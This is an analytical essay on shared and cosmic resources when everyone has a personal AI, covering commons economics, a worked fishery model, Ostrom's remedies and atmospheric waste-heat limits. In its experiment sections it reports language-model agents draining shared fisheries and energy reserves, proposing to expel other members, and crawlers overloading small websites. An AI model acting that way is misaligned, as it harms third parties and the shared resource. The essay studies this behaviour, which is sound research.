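# Shared and Cosmic Resources When Each Person Has an AI: Overuse, Racing and Coordination

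## Personal AIs, reflected goals and shared resources

A personal AI is an AI system that acts for one person and takes direction only from that person, who is called its *principal*, a term borrowed from economics. Two of the largest AI companies say they want everyone to have a personal AI, and much AI safety research concerns how to build one that serves its principal faithfully. Even if that research succeeds, billions of people with loyal and very capable AIs would still share one atmosphere, one set of orbits around the Earth, one Sun and one reachable universe. Each person could use these resources in a way that is sensible for them, and together people could still ruin the resources or waste them in a race to claim them. Economists know this pattern from fisheries and oil fields. Personal AIs would increase the potential losses, because they would let people use and claim far more,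 far faster.

### Working out values, then acting on them

The arrangement has two stages. In the first, a principal works out what they value, with an AI's help. Someone might begin by saying that they care about their children and about old forests. The AI supplies facts the person lacked, points out where the two wishes conflict, and raises the best objections it can find to the person's conclusions. The person keeps revising their answer until further thought no longer changes it. A principal's *reflected goals* are what they would want at the end of this process. In the second stage, the AI acts on those goals by investing, negotiating, and perhaps one day launching spacecraft.

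The second stage requires *intent alignment*. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, explained the term in an interview with AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI risk, as the property that an AI is "trying to do what you want it to do". This definition covers motive but not competence, so an intent-aligned AI can still misread its principal or overlook a side effect, just as a devoted human assistant can. It also doesn't require the principal's goals to be good. As Korinek and Balwit (2022) point out in *Aligned with Whom?*, a person could want an AI to do something that greatly harms others, and the AI would still meet Christiano's definition by trying to do it.

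*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) describes a "performative target shift", in which an AI system's actions alter the values against which people later judge it. When helping a person reflect, an adviser who can find a good argument for anything could lead them to conclusions they would have rejected with a different adviser. It is unclear whether there is always a fact about what someone would want on reflection, independent of who helped them reflect. But the problem of sharing resources arises even if everyone's reflection goes well and every AI is faithful, so it is worth assuming both for the sake of argument.

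### Who proposes it

Leaders of the large companies have announced substantial parts of this arrangement, though nobody at those companies has proposed the whole of it in these terms. In July 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, published a letter, *Personal Superintelligence*, which promised everyone a superhuman AI that they would direct "towards what they value in their own lives". He contrasted this with a future in which a central authority uses superintelligence to automate all valuable work. He mentions reflection only briefly, when he hopes that such an AI would help people become who they aspire to be.

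OpenAI has a similar aim. In *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026) write that one of the company's three main goals is to "give everyone on Earth a personal AGI" (artificial general intelligence) to use however they choose. Altman and Pachocki expect that deciding what is worth doing will remain a key role for people.

The assistants people can buy today are much more modest. Meta launched its Muse assistant in early September 2026, and according to The Irish Times' *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta has reached AI ‘frontier’* (2026), it orders groceries and books travel. Hindustan Times' *AI-powered personal assistants could reshape the digital economy* cites the data provider Sensor Tower's count of more than 10 million Muse downloads in a little over a month. It also describes a rival from the startup Instinct that checks users into flights and finds tickets to sold-out concerts.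 Neither product is built to settle anyone's values, and the downloads are evidence of little beyond demand for an AI that takes one person's orders.

Zuckerberg came closer to the sharing problem in a longer essay of August 2026, Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*. He defines alignment as making sure an agent shares a person's goals rather than the company's, within legal and safety limits. He concedes that no technology can align with everyone's opposing interests at once, and proposes a balance of power in which agents loyal to different people "check and compete with each other". He argues that the courts would become less fair if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, but fairer than they are now if everyone had one.

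That is a reasonable argument against domination, but it doesn't apply well to shared resources. Two brilliant lawyers can offset each other because a judge applies law that neither of them wrote. If two brilliant people pump the same groundwater, neither offsets the other, and the water table falls for both. The essay does deal with one scarce resource, computing power, which Meta would auction so that capacity goes to the uses people value most. Meta can do this because it owns the data centres and can turn away anyone who doesn't pay, whereas nobody owns the atmosphere or can turn people away from using it.

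A better comparison is with cars, which Altman and Pachocki use to discuss society's resilience to AI rather than the use of resources. They write that cars became broadly beneficial because societies introduced traffic laws, driving licences and crash tests. Even careful drivers who all want to get home need a rule about who goes first at a junction.

### What reflection leaves open

Reflection settles what each person wants but not who may use what. Suppose two neighbours share a valley. After long thought, one is sure that it should be used to graze her cattle, and the other is just as sure that it should go back to forest. Neither is confused about their own values, so more clarity about those values will not help them agree.

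Korinek and Balwit call an AI directly aligned if it pursues goals consistent with its operator's, and socially aligned if it pursues goals consistent with those of society, including everyone it affects. In two of their examples, Mark builds a recommendation system to keep people engaged on a social network and finds that it increases political polarization. In one version, he is dismayed because he didn't want this, so direct alignment has failed. In the other, he learns of the polarization and carries on, so direct alignment has succeeded, but social alignment has failed because the polarization harms the public. The software does the same thing in both versions. Reflection might change Mark's mind in the second version, or it might make him more certain that he cares more about keeping users than about avoiding polarization.

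There is also no neutral formula for combining everyone's reflected goals into one plan. Korinek and Balwit cite Kenneth Arrow's theorem that, under conditions that look mild, no method of combining individual rankings yields a consistent social ranking in every case unless one person dictates it. They conclude that people can still agree on part of a ranking and leave the rest open. For shared resources, people would probably agree on avoiding waste, since nearly everyone would rather see a resource well kept than squandered, other things equal, but disagree about how to divide the resource. Reflection could widen the agreement about waste without changing the disagreement over shares.

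An older idea about AI and human values tries to avoid this problem through joint reflection. In 2004 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that an advanced AI should follow humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", which he described as "our wish if we knew more, thought faster", and had grown up farther together. The words "our" and "together" presuppose a single result for everyone, whereas personal AIs would have one result per person.

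Großmann's general concern is that individually aligned systems can form a harmful collective. He quotes a remark by the AI company Anthropic that coordination "doesn't naturally emerge from stronger intelligence nor alignment at the individual level". He also warns against inferring misalignment from a bad result, and compares this mistake to using hindsight in negligence cases, where the law asks what a person could have known beforehand. If personal AIs depleted an aquifer, for example, an inspector could test each one for loyalty to its principal and find nothing wrong. Großmann also calls the pursuit of alignment misguided, but his point about collectives doesn't depend on that claim. A loyal AI may be well worth having even if people still need a rule about water use.

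### Goals that mention their holder and goals that do not

The severity of the problem depends on whether people's reflected goals refer to the people who hold them. Philosophers call goals that do "agent-relative" and goals that don't "agent-neutral". "My family should flourish" is agent-relative. Two people can both hold this goal and still compete, because "my" refers to a different family for each of them. If both families need the valley, any land that one uses is unavailable to the other. "There should be flourishing" is agent-neutral. Two people who share this goal have no conflict of aims, and either could let the other farm the whole valley without regret, provided the other farmed it equally well. They might still disagree about methods or doubt each other's sincerity.

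People with agent-neutral goals can still conflict. Someone who wants the universe full of happy people and someone who wants it left wild both have goals that never mention themselves, but they disagree about what should happen to every star. Their aims stop conflicting only when people hold the same neutral goal. Korinek and Balwit give a related warning about altruists. In theory, a perfect altruist who ran an AI according to society's preferences would solve the social half of the alignment problem, but an altruist who was wrong about those preferences would become a dictator.

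Reflection may well move some people from goals that refer to themselves to goals that don't, but nothing in the process guarantees it. A parent can think for years, with the best help available, and still put their own children first, and it's hard to say what mistake they would have made. Most people probably hold a mixture of both kinds of goal. How much people want also matters. A wish for a comfortable home refers to its holder, but it is soon satisfied and leaves little to fight over.

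### Overuse and racing

A *common-pool resource* is one that is hard to stop people from using, and whatever one person uses is no longer available to others. Groundwater under a village is an example, because any household with a well can pump it, and nobody else can drink the water that household takes. A radio broadcast is not a common-pool resource, because an extra listener takes nothing from the rest.

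*Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) describes an artificial case in which four copies of one language model each manage an electricity supply. Each agent can store energy privately, add to a shared reserve, cut its own demand or request energy from the reserve, which recovers under moderate use and degrades when withdrawals exceed renewal. Each agent's objective is to keep its own service running, and none is explicitly instructed to preserve the reserve. The paper uses the term "system-level alignment failure" for cases where individually harmless actions combine, through a shared environment, into avoidable public harm. The set-up is in one respect harsher than the arrangement with personal AIs, because an AI that understood its principal's reflected goals would know that the principal also suffers if the reserve fails. However, this gives the AI only limited reason to protect the reserve,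 since the principal bears only part of the loss.

The other part is an *externality*, a cost or benefit of an action that falls on people other than the one who decides on it. When a household lights a wood stove, it gets the warmth, but its neighbors breathe much of the smoke. Korinek and Balwit add two conditions: the people affected have not agreed to the effect, and whoever benefits does not compensate them. They also note that the best level of externalities is not necessarily zero. If nobody on the street lit a fire, the air would be clean but the houses would be cold.

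*Overuse* of a shared resource means using it beyond the level that would give its users the most total benefit. Suppose flatmates share one tank of hot water. The last five minutes of a long shower are only mildly pleasant, but they may leave the next person without a warm shower. Whoever is in the shower enjoys the extra minutes while somebody else bears most of the harm, so everybody stays in too long. Simple algebra shows how the excess grows with the number of users.

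*Racing* means spending resources to reach or claim something before others do. One example is hunting for concert tickets, which Hindustan Times lists among the jobs that assistants already do. A fan gains by having an assistant that watches for returned tickets around the clock, but if every fan has one, all that watching changes only who gets in, because the number of seats is fixed. When people compete to possess something, their combined effort can use up much of what it is worth.

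Overuse destroys value when people consume a resource, while racing does so when they compete to possess it. The hot-water tank can show both. Long showers use water for minutes that are worth less than what they displace. If the flatmates then start setting their alarms for five in the morning to be first, they lose sleep without getting any more hot water, and this loss would remain even if the winner took a very short shower.

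The distinction matters because a cure for overuse can make racing worse. A shower timer limits consumption but doesn't remove every reason to get up early. Suppose the flatmates agree instead that whoever gets up first owns the tank for the day. The owner then has a reason to ration the water, since the others will trade favours for it, but everyone has a stronger reason to get up before the others. Overuse and racing can also overlap, when rivals use up the resource in the race to claim it.

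### From the atmosphere to other galaxies

The main danger shifts from overuse to racing with distance from the ground. Everyone already uses the atmosphere, and nobody has to get there first, so the main danger there is overuse. Orbit has both dangers, because operators can crowd the useful altitudes with satellites and debris, and they can also race to take the best positions. Farther out, the Moon, the asteroids, the planets and most of the Sun's output are nearly all unused and unowned, and a principal could have reason to claim part of them long before having any use for it.

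The *cosmic endowment* is all the matter and energy, in our galaxy and others, that a civilization starting from Earth could ever reach and use. It is finite because the expansion of the universe carries sufficiently distant galaxies away faster than any spacecraft could catch up. It is also so large that the Earth, its orbits and even the Sun make up a negligible fraction of it. Anyone whose goals scale with the quantity of resources will therefore focus mostly on other stars, while someone who wants a good life for their grandchildren has much more at stake in the atmosphere. There is also less evidence about more distant resources, since scientists can measure emissions and track satellites but can only model settlement between the stars.

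## How separate users deplete a shared resource

In 1954 the Canadian economist H. Scott Gordon asked why people who fish rich waters tend to stay poor. His answer was that anyone may fish there. More boats arrive as long as boats earn more than their costs, and they stop only when the average catch just pays for the trip. By then the fishery produces no surplus over its costs. Economists call this surplus *rent*, and *Draining the Energy Commons* recounts that, in Gordon's model, coordinated use could have preserved it. A year later Anthony Scott described how the sole owner of a fishery would hold boats back, taking into account how today's catch affects tomorrow's.

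The ecologist Garrett Hardin made the argument famous in *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968), using the example of a shared pasture. A herder who adds an animal gets all the money from selling it but shares the damage from overgrazing with every other herder, so each keeps adding animals until the grass fails. Hardin thought the solution was either private property or coercion that people had agreed to impose on themselves. His pasture is physically ruined, whereas Gordon's fishery could continue for decades with crews working hard only to cover their costs. Gordon's kind of loss is easier to overlook because the resource still looks productive.

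### How the loss grows with the number of users

Suppose two firms fish the same bay. One boat fishing for one day, or a boat-day, costs $20. It brings in $140 worth of fish, minus $1 for every boat-day the two firms fish between them, because each boat leaves fewer fish for the others. The firms' combined surplus is highest at 60 boat-days, when it is $60 per boat-day, or $3,600 in total.

If each firm fishes 30 days, however, either can gain by adding one more. The extra day earns $59 after costs, and the firm loses $1 on each of its other 30 days, so it gains $29. The other firm loses $30. Both firms have the same incentive, so each keeps adding days until it fishes 40. Their joint surplus is then $3,200, or 89% of the maximum.

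The general case replaces the dollar figures with letters. Let *N* users draw on a resource whose yield per unit of use is *a − bX*, where *X* is everyone's use added together, and let each unit of use cost *c*. A user who takes *x* earns *x(a − bX − c)*. Taking slightly more brings in *a − bX − c* per extra unit but lowers the yield on what that user already takes, which costs them *bx*. The user stops when the two are equal:

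a − c − bX = bx

All users face the same condition, so each takes an equal share, *X/N*. Putting that in place of *x* gives

X = N(a − c) / (b(N + 1))

A group that acted as one would count the lower yield on everybody's use, *bX*, and would stop when *a − c − bX = bX*, which gives

X = (a − c) / (2b)

Total surplus is the level of use times the surplus per unit, which comes to *N(a − c)²/(b(N + 1)²)* for separate users and *(a − c)²/(4b)* for the group. Separate users therefore get *4N/(N + 1)²* of the maximum.

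| Users | Total use, compared with the joint optimum | Share of the surplus kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 times | 100% |
| 2 | 1.33 times | 89% |
| 10 | 1.82 times | 33% |
| 100 | 1.98 times | 4% |
| 1,000,000 | 2.00 times | 0.0004% |

As the number of users grows, total use approaches twice the optimum but never reaches it, so a million users take barely more than a hundred do. The surplus still shrinks toward zero, as in Gordon's result, because at twice the optimum the yield per unit of use just covers its cost. The derivation assumes identical users who choose once and make no deals, and it counts only harm to the users themselves. If the fishing also spoiled a beach for people who own no boats, the best level of use would be lower.

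### What capable personal AIs would change

An AI that designs the boat, plans the route and does the bookkeeping would lower *c*. A lower cost raises total use and the amount of surplus lost, which grows with the square of *a − c*. The *share* lost stays the same, because *4N/(N + 1)²* doesn't depend on *c*. If a boat-day had cost $80, the best possible surplus in the bay would have been $900, and the two firms would have wasted $100 of it. At $20, they waste $400 out of $3,600.

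In this model, the firms are still better off with cheaper boats. But when a stock has to regrow, cheaper access can reduce the catch. In the standard fishery model, which combines Gordon's economics with the work of the biologist Milner Schaefer, a stock regrows fastest at half its natural size. Under open access, boats keep fishing until a day's catch only just covers the day's cost, so lower costs leave fewer fish. Once the stock is below half its natural size, any further fall in cost reduces the total catch. High costs protect many resources today, though nobody planned it. For example, a deep aquifer stays full as long as pumping costs more than the water is worth.

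*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) points to the rebound effect, in which people respond to a more efficient factory by producing and consuming substantially more. It forecasts that the scale of economic activity will far outweigh any efficiency gains. That forecast depends on how much more of something people want once it gets cheaper. An AI that halves the water a crop needs could relieve an aquifer if people already have enough to eat, but one that halves the cost of pumping gives farmers no reason to pump less.

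Personal AIs would also increase the number of users. Most people have no effect on a distant fishery because they lack the money, skill and time to send a boat there. If AIs supplied the skill and time and reduced the money needed, a fishery used by ten firms might come to be used by a thousand people, and the share of the surplus that users together kept would fall from 33% to 0.4%.

AI agents can use up a shared resource faster than it regrows and faster than people can agree on rules for it. This has already happened on a small scale with web crawlers, the programs AI companies use to copy web pages. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* that crawlers competing for training data sent so many requests to some small code-hosting sites that the sites went down, though nobody had meant to attack them. They add that AI assistants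 will make choices about shared resources too fast and too often for users to approve each one. A user can realistically oversee only the general policy, so the wording of that policy matters.

The same AIs would be better at forecasting, monitoring and negotiation, but better forecasting alone would not prevent overuse. The users in the derivation already predict one another perfectly, and a hundred of them still lose 96% of the surplus. Foresight helps more when the same users return to the same resource. *Draining the Energy Commons* calculated what four self-interested users would do with its shared energy reserve if each valued every round at 95% of the one before. They preserved it, as a single planner would have, and ran it down only in calculations that gave later rounds less weight. But each of the four users stands to receive about a quarter of the reserve's future value. With a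 million users, that share would be a millionth, and patience alone would do much less to protect the reserve.

Monitoring supports promises of the form "I'll hold back as long as you do", which can sustain cooperation among users who care enough about later rounds. In a large group, however, if one pumper in a million cheats and the others respond by pumping freely, they mostly punish each other. Penalizing only the cheat works better, but someone needs the authority to do it. Lower costs, new users and faster use increase pressure on a resource without any coordination, while monitoring does little good until there is a rule to monitor.

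### Direct and social alignment

The firms in the bay overfish even though their managers understand the situation and serve their firms loyally. Replacing the managers with intent-aligned AIs would not change the derivation. Each AI would be directly aligned, in Korinek and Balwit's terms, and the group would still overfish. A socially aligned AI would differ in one term of the algebra, counting the lower yield on everybody's use, *bX*, instead of only on its own principal's use, *bx*. Making an AI more faithful to its principal improves its estimate of *bx* but gives it no reason to consider the losses to everyone else.

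The exception is a principal who cares about the others, as Korinek and Balwit's perfect altruist does. To see how much altruism would be enough, suppose every user gives each other user's profit a weight *w*, where 0 means indifference and 1 means caring about that person as much as oneself. A user then stops when *a − c − bX = bx + wb(X − x)*. With a very large number of users, the share of the surplus kept approaches *4w/(1 + w)²*, the same share that *1/w* selfish users would keep. If *w* were one tenth, even a billion users would keep about a third of the surplus.

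With a billion users, giving each stranger's interests a weight of one tenth means that strangers' interests together outweigh the user's own by a hundred million to one. Someone who cared as much about all the strangers combined as about themselves would have a *w* of one billionth, and if everyone were like that, they would still lose nearly all of the surplus. Ordinary generosity can save a resource shared by a village, but when billions share it, reflection would have to make people close to impartial before their generosity helped much.

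Korinek and Balwit therefore look for remedies in social norms, laws and taxes. They favor a tax over a ban where some use is worthwhile but people left to themselves would use too much. In the bay, the right tax is $30 per boat-day, which is what an extra day costs the other firm when both fish 30 days. With that tax, each firm chooses 30 days out of self-interest, and the bay yields its full $3,600, part of it as tax revenue that can go back to the firms. For *N* users the tax is *(a − c)(N − 1)/(2N)*. The tax authority must know the yield and the cost and be able to see who is fishing.

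They also propose imposing norms directly on AI systems, as well as on the people who operate them. One of their arguments is that an algorithm can be easier to check than a person, as with bias in lending decisions. An AI that refused to exceed a catch limit, whatever its principal wanted, would fit this proposal. It would no longer be a personal AI in the strict sense, because someone other than its principal would also be directing it.

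### Ostrom's reply to Hardin

Many shared pastures had not failed, contrary to Hardin's argument. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom gathered the evidence in *Governing the Commons* (1990). The villagers of Törbel in the Swiss Alps had grazed a common summer pasture for centuries under a rule that nobody could send up more cows than they could feed over the winter. At Alanya in Turkey, fishers had quarreled over the best spots until they listed the sites, drew lots for them and had every boat move along by one site each day. If a crew stayed too long at a good site, the next crew would arrive to claim it, so the fishers enforced the scheme largely by going to their assigned sites.

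Ostrom recognized that users don't always manage this, and she also described fisheries, some of them elsewhere in Turkey, where they had failed. She objected that Hardin had assumed people couldn't talk to each other or change the rules, and had then treated the outcome as inevitable. *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (2026) summarizes this research as showing that groups can devise their own rules, monitoring and institutions for many kinds of shared resource.

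She drew eight conditions from the arrangements that lasted:

- It is clear who may use the resource and where it ends.
- The rules suit local conditions, and people's benefits are in proportion to what they contribute.
- Most of the people who live under the rules can take part in changing them.
- Monitors are users themselves or answer to the users.
- Penalties start small and rise with repeated or serious offenses.
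- Users have a cheap, quick way to settle disputes.
- Outside governments accept the users' right to organize.
- For larger resources, local groups sit inside wider ones.

Several of these conditions change quantities in the algebra. A boundary limits *N*, and monitoring and penalties raise the private cost of taking more, much as a tax does. Personal AIs could help a great deal with some of these conditions, since using them to watch a fishing ground or settle a dispute over whose turn it was would cost almost nothing. They would help less with boundaries, which are hard to set for a resource like the air.

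Ostrom's evidence has limits. She compared cases and didn't run experiments, so arrangements that lasted may have had other advantages, such as stable families who expected to be neighbors for generations. She also deliberately studied small resources, each located within one country, that between about 50 and 15,000 people depended on. Her condition about nested groups addresses larger scales, but it is far less certain whether it extends to space, where no community yet lives. Korinek and Balwit add that larger groups generally agree on less, and a group's internal agreement can also harm outsiders, as when one village's farmers share a river well among themselves but leave no water for the next village.

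### Language models in a shared fishery

Researchers have started to study this kind of problem with AI agents as the users. The best-known test is GovSim, which Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Cooperate or Collapse*. Five agents, all running the same language model, fish a lake that starts with 100 tons of fish. Each month they choose their catches in private, find out what everyone took, and talk. The remaining fish then double, up to 100 tons, so the agents can take 10 tons each indefinitely. If the stock falls below 5 tons, fishing ends for good. Two other versions use the same arithmetic for shepherds sharing a pasture and factories sharing a river.

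Piatti and colleagues ran each model 15 times across the three versions and counted how often the resource lasted the full 12 months. GPT-4o did best, at 53%, followed by Claude 3 Opus at 47% and GPT-4 Turbo at 40%. Most of the smaller models used up the resource in the first month.

Even selfish agents would have gained from restraint. Agents that emptied the lake in the first month ended up with about 20 tons of fish each, while agents that shared it carefully for a year could have had 120. Piatti and colleagues attribute most failures to poor foresight. When they gave each agent one extra sentence stating how much every agent could catch without shrinking the stock, groups lasted four months longer on average. Removing the monthly conversation increased overuse by 22%.

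One test came closer to a real conflict of interest. A newcomer, instructed to maximize its own profit and ignore everyone else's welfare, joined a settled group of four GPT-4o agents. The survival rate fell from 53% to 33%, and the average catch roughly halved. In some runs the others persuaded the newcomer to hold back.

Newer models have done better. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) repeated the fishery with three runs per model. DeepSeek-V3, which was new at the time, lasted all 12 months in every run and caught 119.4 of a possible 120 tons per agent. GPT-4o-mini, a small model, failed in the first month of every run without the extra sentence and succeeded in every run with it. In mixed groups, four DeepSeek agents and one GPT-4o-mini survived every run. With two GPT-4o-minis, the group survived one run out of three, and with three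 it never got past the first month. The agents couldn't talk until after the first catch, which was often too late to save the fishery.

Agents with better foresight can still deplete a shared resource. The 2026 experiment in *Draining the Energy Commons* used newer models from three companies and gave the agents no way to communicate. All three kinds of model preserved the energy reserve when their combined demand was no more than it could replace. When demand exceeded the maximum replacement rate by 10% or 20%, all three depleted the reserve, even though they could still have used it sustainably. The agents behaved like users who give later rounds much less weight than the 95% used in the calculation, and they ended up with worse electricity service themselves.

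Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, tried something close to Ostrom's remedy. Five agents shared a fishery, and each needed seven units of fish per round to avoid starving. They could write laws as short computer programs, test them and vote on them, and the software enforced the laws that passed. When fish were plentiful, 75% of runs lasted to the end without starvation if the agents could make laws, compared with 52.5% if they could not. The difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so it is suggestive at best.

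When the lake could no longer feed all five agents, the ability to make laws raised the share only from zero to 2.5%. The agents often proposed laws that would expel a named member, but passed 1.6% of them. A shared treasury of 100 units, which the agents could vote to distribute, raised the share to 27.5%, mostly with all five members still in place. This fits the common observation that people who share a resource agree on rules more easily when the rules don't ruin anyone.

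### What these games show about agents with separate principals

In most of these games, the agents don't act on behalf of anyone, so no person depends on the catch. Five copies of one model with identical instructions are also more like a single decision-maker than like five people with different lives. Because they reason alike, copies may find cooperation unusually easy, or they may all make the same mistake at once. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) points out that GovSim also gives every agent the same role and the same right to fish, which is rarely true of people. *Social Priors* (2026) replaced just one of the five agents in the fishery with a more prosocial or a more antisocial one, and the outcome changed for the whole group.

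The results also depend heavily on wording. Curvo and colleagues kept GovSim's arithmetic but told the agents they were housemates clearing away rubbish. Eight of eleven models succeeded in every run, compared with three of the eleven when the resource was fish. In Rehm's experiment, one law that expelled a member won 8% of votes when the ballot named that member and 55% when the expulsion would happen later. *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* (2026) cites similar effects of framing in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the standard two-player test of cooperation. A success rate such as GPT-4o's 53% is therefore best read as a result for one model with one set of instructions, and it is weak evidence of how a much more capable AI would act for someone who really wanted the fish.

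Researchers also cannot safely use these agents as stand-ins for the principals. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) found that a language model reproduced the overall course of cooperation in an experiment with people, including an early decline that later leveled off, but did not match how individuals behaved. People may also choose differently when an agent acts for them. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes experiments in which people bargained more fairly through a programmed agent than in person. If that carries over to fisheries, principals might tell their AIs to take less than they would take themselves, but a bargaining game with one partner is very different from a resource shared by a million anonymous users.

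In the study closest to each person having an AI, Willis and colleagues modeled assistants working for separate users. They asked three language models to write strategies for a common-pool game, telling them to be selfish for half the strategies and to consider the group for the other half. They then simulated 512 users who could see roughly how well others were doing and tended to copy the model and instructions of those who earned more. In groups of four, 56% of users ended up with group-minded instructions, and the groups achieved 91% of the possible welfare. In groups of 64, those figures were 19% and 15%.

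The direction matches the algebra, which gives 64% for four users and 6% for 64, but the payoffs differ too much for either set of numbers to confirm the other. The mechanism is more worrying than poor arithmetic because it doesn't require an AI to make a mistake. A user notices that a neighbor's selfish assistant earns more and switches to the same instructions. Real users might switch more slowly or care about things other than earnings, and Willis and colleagues say their model leaves out these possibilities. Their assistants were also anonymous and unable to communicate, so the experiment doesn't show whether negotiated limits would have saved the groups of 64.

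## The atmosphere: emissions, waste heat and deliberate cooling

Everyone on Earth already uses the atmosphere, so *N* in the fishery algebra is about eight billion. The atmosphere is also harder to manage than a fishery because carbon dioxide lasts so long. *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities* (Weitzman 2015) estimates, as a rule of thumb, that if all emissions stopped at once, about 70% of the extra carbon dioxide would remain in the air after a century and about 40% after a thousand years.

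Economists call carbon dioxide a *stock pollutant* because the damage depends on how much has built up, not only on this year's emissions. Smoke from a wood stove clears within days, and a lake can restock itself if people fish it lightly, but no comparable level of carbon emissions is safe to continue indefinitely. Even if the world held its emissions steady, the concentration would keep rising.

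Suppose a tonne of carbon dioxide does $200 of damage in total. If the damage falls evenly on eight billion people, the person who emits the tonne bears a few millionths of a cent of it. Much of the damage falls on people not yet born, and no personal AI negotiates for them unless a living principal asks it to.

### What AI adds to emissions

AI systems themselves account for a small but fast-growing part of the problem. The International Energy Agency (IEA)'s *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* reports that data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, 17% more than the year before. The agency expects them to use about 950 TWh in 2030, around 3% of the world's electricity. Total electricity use grew 3% in 2025, and Bloomberg's *Global 2025 Power Demand Rose as EV, Data Centers Grew, IEA Says* (2026) reports that industry, household appliances and commercial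 buildings were still the main reasons.

Emissions are less certain, because they depend on which power stations supply the data centres. IEA's *AI and climate change* puts them at around 180 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, about 0.5% of the 35,000 million tonnes from burning fuel worldwide. The agency's newer projection is around 350 million tonnes in 2035. In an article for RiEnergia, an Italian energy magazine, IEA analysts give 500 million tonnes for a case of rapid AI adoption. They think fears that AI will greatly accelerate climate change are overstated, as are hopes that AI alone will solve it.

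Giving everyone a capable agent could raise or lower these projections. The IEA calculates that if simple AI text queries replaced every conventional internet search, they would use less than 4 TWh a year. But agentic tasks, in which an AI works through many steps by itself, can use hundreds or thousands of times more energy per query. At a thousand times the energy, the same number of queries would use nearly 4,000 TWh, about eight times what all data centres used in 2025. However, the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold each year. Another year at that rate would cut the 4,000 TWh to about 400.

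What people do with their AIs could affect emissions more than the data centres do. The IEA estimates that faster economic growth due to AI would raise world energy demand by 1% to 4% in 2035. The figure is low partly because the agency expects this growth mainly in rich countries' office-based services, which use relatively little energy. An AI that could cheaply organize the building of a second home or a private aircraft would not fit that assumption. AI can also save energy. PC Gamer's *Report estimates AI energy demands will quadruple in the next few years* quotes an IEA estimate that existing AI applications could cut emissions by 1,400 million tonnes in 2035. That is several times what the data centres would emit, but it depends on people adopting the applications and not spending the savings on more consumption.

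### Cheap clean energy and carbon removal

Clean energy could solve most of the emissions problem without anyone cooperating. If solar power with storage costs less than coal, even a selfish user will choose it, and a personal AI shopping for electricity will find it. The IEA's *Global energy demand growth was met by diverse range of sources* reports that in 2025 solar panels were, for the first time, the largest contributor to growth in the world's energy supply.

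Growth in clean supply doesn't by itself close old power stations. As buyers leave coal and oil, those fuels get cheaper, which may give someone a new reason to burn them. O'Neill and colleagues recommend caps on resource use to deal with this rebound effect. A binding cap on carbon would prevent cheaper energy from raising emissions, but people would have to agree on the cap and enforce it. They would give up less by agreeing as clean energy becomes cheaper.

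Carbon removal, which takes carbon dioxide back out of the air, is harder to leave to individuals. Someone who pays $50 to remove a tonne that would have done $200 of damage makes the world $150 better off but themselves almost $50 poorer. Better AI might bring the price down to $5, but a selfish individual still wouldn't pay it. A large country that suffered 5% of the damage might, because each tonne would do it $10 of damage, so it would gain from removing carbon even if nobody else helped. If removal became very cheap, a few large countries could therefore shrink the problem a great deal without relying on individuals to pay.

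### The heat limit

Energy use warms the planet even when it emits no carbon, because nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. A data centre turns its electricity into heat within moments, while a train does so more slowly, through its motors, its brakes and the air it pushes aside. Efficient machines do more with each unit of energy, but that energy still becomes heat.

Waste heat adds very little warming today. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, spread the world's energy use over the Earth's surface and get about 0.04 watts per square metre, compared with 2.7 from the greenhouse gases people have added. To reach 1 watt per square metre over the Earth's 5.1 × 10¹⁴ square metres, people would have to release 510 terawatts (TW). Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, put current energy use at 633 exajoules a year, or about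 20 TW, so it would have to grow about 25-fold, which is a little under five doublings.

Balbi and Lingam also derive the warming from the balance between the energy that reaches the Earth's surface and the energy that leaves it. Where *Q* is the waste heat per square metre, *S* is the sunlight arriving at the top of the atmosphere (1,360 watts per square metre), *A* is the share that the planet reflects (0.3) and *T* is the average surface temperature (288 kelvin), the warming is

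ΔT = T × [(1 + 4Q / ((1 − A)S))^(1/4) − 1]

For *Q* = 1 this gives 0.3°C. Balbi and Lingam consider this an underestimate because the formula omits atmospheric changes that would add to the warming. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's 2021 assessment includes such changes. Its central estimate is that doubling carbon dioxide, which adds about 3.9 watts per square metre, eventually causes 3°C of warming, or nearly 0.8°C for each watt per square metre.

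The warming becomes dangerous after about nine doublings of energy use. *Population Growth, Energy Use* (Mullan and Haqq-Misra, 2018) calculates that waste heat would warm the Earth by 7°C at about 12,000 TW and 12°C at about 22,000 TW. Balbi and Lingam cite research suggesting that a rapid rise of around 6°C could collapse biodiversity worldwide, and that 12°C could make large regions too hot for people to live in.

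| World energy use | Doublings from today | Years at 2% annual growth | Warming from waste heat alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 TW | 0 | 0 | about 0.01°C |
| 510 TW | 4.7 | about 160 | 0.3 to 0.8°C |
| 12,000 TW | 9.2 | about 320 | 7°C |
| 22,000 TW | 10.1 | about 350 | 12°C |

The last two rows rest on simple physics like Balbi and Lingam's, and the panel's higher sensitivity would bring those limits forward by about one doubling. Growth of 2% a year is close to the average of the past 60 years. Nachtrieb and Smith also consider growth of 15% a year, the recent rate for data centres, and find that the Earth would reach the boiling point of water in 67 years. That calculation applies the 15% rate to all energy use, but data centres account for well under 1% of it. If only data centres grew at that rate, they would take about 60 years to reach even 510 TW, over 9,000 times the power they use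 today. Nachtrieb and Smith list forces that could slow the growth, such as higher electricity prices. Smith works for Blue Origin, a rocket company that would profit if industry moved into space.

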